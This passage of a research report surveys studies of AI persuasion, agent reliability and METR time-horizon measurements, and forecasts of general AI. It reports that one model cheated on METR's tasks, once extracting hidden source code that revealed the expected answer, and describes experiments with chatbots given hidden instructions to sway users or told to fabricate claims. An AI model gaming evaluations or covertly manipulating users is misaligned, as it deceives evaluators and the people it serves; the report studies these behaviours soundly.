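Someone who wants to spread a false claim can also have a model argue for it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes such arguments persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The team then used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

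The checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The most effective strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be persuasive. But this strategy made the models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The table shows the effects of some other changes, in percentage points.

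| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models: a second model picks the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models: further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B: instruction to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

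The last two rows suggest that the false claims were not what persuaded people, although the first two look like a trade-off between persuasion and truth. Accuracy could rise without reducing persuasion, and telling the model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and once the team controlled for it, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims instead of ten runs out of accurate ones. However, the instruction to fabricate barely changed how much the model made up, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model made up far more.

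### AI against debaters and canvassers

The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In text conversations they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

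Speed seems to explain much of AI's advantage over the debaters. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 90 seconds. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching.

The most useful result for a propagandist is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This comparison rests on only 13 groups, but it agrees with the 2025 experiments.

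When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss politics with someone who was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

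The researchers treated one survey question, on support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, as if it were a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

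The hidden instructions had few chances to work because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the team added features to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of the participants never encountered it. When it did come up, the discussion was usually brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing users.

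Timing explains part of the gap. The team measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same held here, the open conversation's effect would shrink to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a heated election.

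### Whether inaccuracy limits disinformation

Inaccuracy barely hinders someone who uses a model to persuade. The listeners in these experiments could not tell true claims from false ones, so a model that hallucinates a fifth of its claims can still change minds. But hallucination doesn't seem to help much either. A propagandist gains more from a model that produces many relevant claims quickly, and much more from getting people to talk to the model at all.

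Planted falsehoods are different because the propagandist depends on the chatbot making a mistake. A model that weighed its sources well, or abstained when it found only one doubtful site, would be of little use to propagandists. In that sense unreliability does help disinformation, though NPR's results suggest that chatbots with web access are already less prone to it than a page of search links. False news also has many other sources. Lawfare notes that several analyses of the last US presidential election found that falsehoods still came mainly from simple video edits, memes and manipulated headlines.

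The largest gap in the evidence is how false answers affect the people who read them. The audits recorded what chatbots wrote, but not whether anyone believed it or passed it on. The persuasion experiments measured whether people changed their minds, but the eight-week trial varied how openly the chatbot argued, not whether its claims were true. AI companies' threat reports describe influence operations that use models but seldom show whether readers were convinced. A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots that make the same number of claims but differ widely in how many are false, then track people's beliefs for months. The researchers would have to correct the false claims afterwards, and the corrections might not undo all the damage.

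## Measurements of AI agents on long tasks

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to build a program or analyse a dataset, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Researchers therefore measure the length of tasks that agents can finish and how reliably they finish them.

### The compounding argument

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that nobody repairs an error. The chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

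$$p^n$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it will complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Galactica, used this argument against language models in 2023, applying it to individual tokens. He argued that if every token has some chance of taking an answer off course, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the answer's length. He concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

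The usual reply is that agents detect and repair many of their errors. When a program fails to run, for example, the agent can read the error message and try again. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it completes the task about 90% of the time. AI could hardly have written the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without such repairs.

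Agents can repair some of their errors, which weakens the compounding argument but doesn't refute it, because the errors that remain still compound. An agent also has to notice an error before it can repair it. In MIRAGE-Bench, an agent sent private information to the wrong person even though its screen showed that the chat had not switched. An invented fact is even harder to catch because it produces no error message.

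By the same arithmetic, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can do. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising that rate to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a 693-step task.

### METR's time horizons

Steps are hard to count consistently across tasks, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

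METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

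Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success also evidently depends heavily on the particular task, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every 12-hour task. The compounding formula doesn't account for this variation. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been independent with a 50% chance of success, six attempts would have given the same result on only about 3% of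 tasks.

The table gives some of METR's estimates. The one for Claude Opus 4.5 was made in December 2025 with an earlier version of the test, and the others are from 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
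| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the 11.3-hour estimate, but METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

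Figures for 80% success are scarcer. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR's report on Sol gives no 80% figure. As of October 2026, METR had published no horizon at all for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### How exact the horizons are

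The wide intervals in the table come mostly from a shortage of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often has to guess how long the long ones would take a person. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. In May 2026, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

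Estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR leaves out people who attempted a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

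The rate of growth is much more certain. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change the trend. METR estimates that the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

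### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord turned the compounding argument into a model that researchers can test on METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. One explanation for a constant hazard is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent must succeed at every one. The chance of success then halves with each additional $T_{50}$ of task length:

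$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

Rearranging this gives the horizon for any success rate $q$:

$$T_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours can complete tasks longer than a workday half the time. Its 80% horizon is 10 × 0.322 hours, or about 3.2 hours. Its 99% horizon is 10 × 0.0145 hours, or about 9 minutes, so it could be trusted at the 99% level only with very short tasks.

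Ord's model fit the early data reasonably well but was too optimistic about short tasks. For GPT-5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of METR's 25. Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a more general model, the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard can change as a task goes on:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is Ord's model, and with $k$ below 1 the hazard falls over time. Hamilton found a $k$ below 1 for every AI model, so Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his original hypothesis was probably wrong. He puts the typical $k$ at about 0.6 for AI, compared with 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

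| Hazard | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ($k = 1$) | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Typical for AI ($k = 0.6$) | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Human ($k = 0.37$) | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 31% |

A falling hazard raises predicted success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The 0.4-second figure for people is absurd, which suggests that the curve is unreliable so far from the data.

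Hamilton takes the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, and that people do this better. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their $k$ was no closer to the human value. Error correction would make the hazard fall, but so would a mixture of tasks. Suppose that an agent has a 100-hour horizon on half of all tasks and a one-hour horizon on the other half. Even if the hazard within each group is constant, the average success rate falls from 75% on one-hour tasks to 50% on five-hour tasks, and then only to 47% on ten-hour tasks. GPT-5 always passed or always failed many of its tasks, which suggests that such a mixture is part of the explanation. Longer tasks also tend to be more difficult in other ways, as Hamilton points out, and METR's data cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

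### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of the models. They nearly agree for success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord notes that Hamilton's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. He leans slightly towards Hamilton's curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

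More data could settle this, but METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. The suite that Fithian analysed has 228 tasks in total. METR's estimate is plausible because it takes roughly 300 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

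Even the 80% horizon depends partly on how a model performs on much harder tasks. METR's curve has only two parameters, so improvement on very hard tasks can flatten it and make the model appear worse on easier ones. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, which is reasonable but untested. This matters because, as METR acknowledges, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

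### Reliability apart from average accuracy

Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The higher figure matters to an attacker who needs to break in only once, and the lower one to a company that needs every refund handled correctly.

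*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) derives twelve measures from this kind of reasoning, which is standard in aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

The measures cover four qualities:

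- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives when the team rewords the instructions, changes data formats or makes tools fail.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety, in this study, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

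Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. Most handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of the request changed. Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than before. A user who checked only the results the agent was unsure of would therefore still miss many errors.

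Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the team defines consistency. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

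$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If it improves and succeeds in three of the five, its score falls to 0.04, so progress on hard tasks can lower consistency for a while. An agent also loses points for reaching the right answer by different routes, which would matter to an auditor but not to most users. These scoring choices don't affect the findings on rephrased instructions or confidence, which are therefore harder to dismiss. The team used only one agent design for each benchmark, so the same models might do better with a different design.

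### Freelance projects and office work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, require little background knowledge, and have success criteria that a program can check. Its 50% horizons are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

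*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's own researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks depend on judgment, which was also a weakness of the agents that wrote research papers.

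In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI's staff. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

Results on paid freelance work have improved very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Agents still fall short of the professional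 on most projects, but the best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, so any estimate of what they can't do may soon be out of date.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete work for the company's own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These rates are lower than one would expect from METR's horizons. An agent with a 12-hour horizon should complete 84% of three-hour tasks under Ord's original model, or 74% with a $k$ of 0.6. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

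Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's test, and the company's employees choose which tasks to give the agents. If employees learn what agents are good at and give them more of those tasks, the success rate will rise even if the models stay the same. The rate will understate any improvement in the models if employees start handing over harder tasks. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

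## What unreliability implies for forecasts of general AI

Definitions of general AI differ in how much error they allow, so an agent that completes half of its tasks without help could be close to general AI under one definition and far from it under another. Two people can therefore agree about every measurement so far and still disagree about when general AI will arrive.

### How definitions treat error

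Researchers dispute both parts of the concept of general AI, intelligence and generality, as *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) documents. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter with a score. They define general AI as AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They divide human ability into ten areas, based on a standard theory of intelligence, and give each area 10 points, so general AI would score 100.

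Avoiding hallucination is worth four of those points. One sample question is which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a model should reply that he never fought there. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 points in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero out of four for hallucination, so none of the 30-point gain came from making fewer things up.

A model that kept hallucinating but had every other ability would score 96 on the scale proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. It would not qualify as general AI under their strict definition, although the score sounds close. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting all areas equally because a system that cannot retain anything new loses only 10 points. The same objection applies to hallucination, since a false memory can spoil work in areas that the score counts separately. Hendrycks and colleagues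 also say that their score does not directly predict automation.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By that standard, errors matter only if they make the work worse than a person's.

Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked the same about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

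### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used those words at a press briefing the day before the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but now thought it might happen. The company's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) is more restrained, calling Astra the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed but making no claim about general AI. The Next Web notes that OpenAI was planning to list its shares, which gave it a financial interest in the declaration.

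Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023 that general AI was already here. By generality they meant breadth, and they argued that a system can be general and still make mistakes, as people do. They listed invented citations and court cases among the flaws of the models of the time. They predicted that, decades later, people would still regard those models as the first general AI, much as they regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

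Models have since become much better at arithmetic, another flaw on their list, though they still invent citations. But the prediction is about what people will call these models, so error rates can't refute it. Brockman's claim is easier to test because OpenAI has its own definition. Astra seems to fall short of that definition, since its work matched or exceeded a professional's on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

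### Marcus and LeCun on language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the 100-point definition, is the best-known critic who treats hallucination as a sign of a basic defect. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) lists things that smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with, and the first is "not make stuff up". Marcus has long argued that developers should combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which handle facts and rules explicitly.

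Yann LeCun's objection is broader. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that most information about the physical world is less predictable. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He expects the next breakthrough to come from "world models", which learn physical laws and predict the results of actions (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. He therefore has a commercial interest in this view.

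Doubts like these were common among researchers in early 2025. For a report that March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI, and most doubted that the problem of factual errors would soon be solved. Those answers are now out of date, since they came before nearly every model in this report's tables.

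In January 2025, LeCun said that within three to five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. Nearly two years later, language models are still central to the leading systems, but his deadline has not passed. At the end of 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, Marcus listed ten tasks that he doubted AI would master by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Marcus counted approximately zero of them as solved.

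That count looks too low. One of the ten tasks is to turn written mathematical proofs, with little human help, into a form that a computer can check. AI has done this for many proofs, though perhaps not yet for arbitrary ones. Another is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. Models often do this but, as Marcus argues, not reliably.

What unreliability implies for general AI depends heavily on whether "language models" means the models alone or also systems that combine them with other tools. A system that writes proofs in Lean combines a neural network with a symbolic checker, which is roughly the kind of hybrid that Marcus favours. Its success is compatible with his claim that language models need other components, but it also suggests that those components may be fairly easy to add. The impossibility proofs don't strengthen his case much either, because the most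 general ones apply to every computer program, including a world model.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

Some researchers think the date of general AI matters less than how quickly people can put AI to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that large economic and social effects would take decades, partly because AI is unreliable and organisations are slow to adopt tools whose errors are dangerous. They cite a sepsis-prediction program that did well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. The program was not a language model, but language models show a similar gap between tests and real use.

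Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for stronger models. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Even if AI found promising drugs much faster, clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask which parts of that delay regulators could safely remove.

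They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the small test in which experts rejected both of the agents' papers, but the gap also appears in METR's measurements and in OpenAI's figures for its own staff.

Twenty months is too short to test a prediction about decades, and early signs are mixed. In August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Marcus quotes, the San Francisco Federal Reserve's new estimates of total-factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) were "not pretty". That is consistent with AI having slow effects. But Utah allowed AI to automate prescription renewals within a few years of ChatGPT's release, so some institutions can move quickly. None of this excludes general AI in 2027 or 2028, but it implies that the world might look fairly ordinary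 for some time afterwards.

### The AI Futures Project and errors as a delay

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect progress to reduce unreliability. In their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Their forecasts centre on two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

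*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a reliability threshold in its forecast, based on the length of task an agent must complete with 80% success to count as an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of that length from three years of human work to one. He assumed that task lengths double every four months, so this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, because a factor of three is 1.6 doublings.

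By the same arithmetic, if coding agents had to succeed 99% of the time instead of 80%, their 80% horizon would have to be 22 times longer under Ord's constant-hazard model. That would take about 4.5 doublings, or 18 months. With the falling hazard that Ord now considers typical for AI, it would take 7.5 doublings, or two and a half years. On these assumptions, unreliability would delay the milestone but not prevent it.

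The weakest assumption is that time horizons at 99% reliability grow as fast as those METR can measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also concede that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

Their record so far is respectable. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The table compares some dated forecasts, including two by Elon Musk that Marcus quotes and one by Cotra.

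| Made in | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any one person around the end of 2025 | It did not happen |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: superintelligence by the end of 2027 | About 75% of the predicted pace by July 2026 |
| January 2026 | Cotra: a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours within two months; METR's later estimates are too uncertain to settle it |
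| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | He revised it in November |
| August 2026 | Musk: AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | Open |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Open |

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Musk moved his predicted date back by two years, while Cotra felt by March that a forecast made in January was much too conservative. Forecasters who shift their expectations this far in three months are at least responding to evidence, but their current dates could easily shift again.

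### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November change was based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal benchmark scores, computing budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

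The figure of two is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration. Internal models make the acceleration much clearer, but outsiders cannot test them.

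Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities improve because developers use more training compute and because better methods make each unit of compute go further. Suppose that better methods used to supply a share $s$ of the progress and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of

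$$1+\frac{1}{s}$$

If $s$ is between one half and two thirds, the factor is 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain. Finding better methods takes both labour from researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so raising it by a factor of 2 to 3 requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find, which could raise the required increase to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a gain of about 12 times. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

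A gain of 10 is hard to reconcile with the success rates that OpenAI has reported for its own agents. Suppose that a task takes a researcher $T$ hours, that an agent gets it right with probability $p$, and that the researcher spends $c$ hours checking and redoes any failure. The researcher's speed then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{T}{c+(1-p)T}$$

For a three-hour task, OpenAI's 46% success rate and a 20-minute check give a speedup factor of about 1.5. If the check takes two hours, the researcher would be faster without the agent. Even if checking took no time, a factor of 10 would require a success rate of at least 90%. The formula leaves out retries and experiments that researchers would otherwise not have had time to run, and Anthropic's internal models may be better than OpenAI's. But it gives some reason to think that either the gain in labour is smaller or METR's estimate of the overall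 pace is somewhat high.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-driven progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

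### Does hallucination mean that general AI is far off?

To conclude from the fact that models still hallucinate that general AI is far off, one needs three further premises, none of which is secure: general AI must almost never state falsehoods, nothing outside the model can make up for its errors, and the errors will decline slowly.

Scientists often misreported the papers they cited long before chatbots existed, and nobody concludes that they lacked general intelligence. But institutions can manage human errors more easily, because different people tend to make different ones. If three independent reviewers each miss a mistake 20% of the time, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. Three copies of one model that fail on the same cases could all miss it 20% of the time. An AI that is as accurate as a person on average may therefore be less safe to rely on, especially if millions of people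 use the same one.

Strict checks that are easy to run can also make up for a model's errors, as Lean does in mathematics, but such checks seldom exist for a legal memo or the conclusion of a research paper.

Errors could also fall quickly. Top scores on AA-Omniscience rose steeply in less than a year. METR's assessment suggests that models that still hallucinate can help build better ones, so progress could accelerate before the faults disappear. But faster progress might not fix every fault, because developers improve fastest on what they can score. For instance, Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience on accuracy but is still far from the best at abstaining.

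Hallucination is therefore weak evidence about when AI will match people at most checkable work. It is a better reason to expect a delay before AI can work unsupervised where mistakes are harmful and hard to detect. Someone whose definition of general AI includes being trusted with such work should predict a later date than someone who defines it by abilities alone.

### Do solved benchmarks mean general competence?

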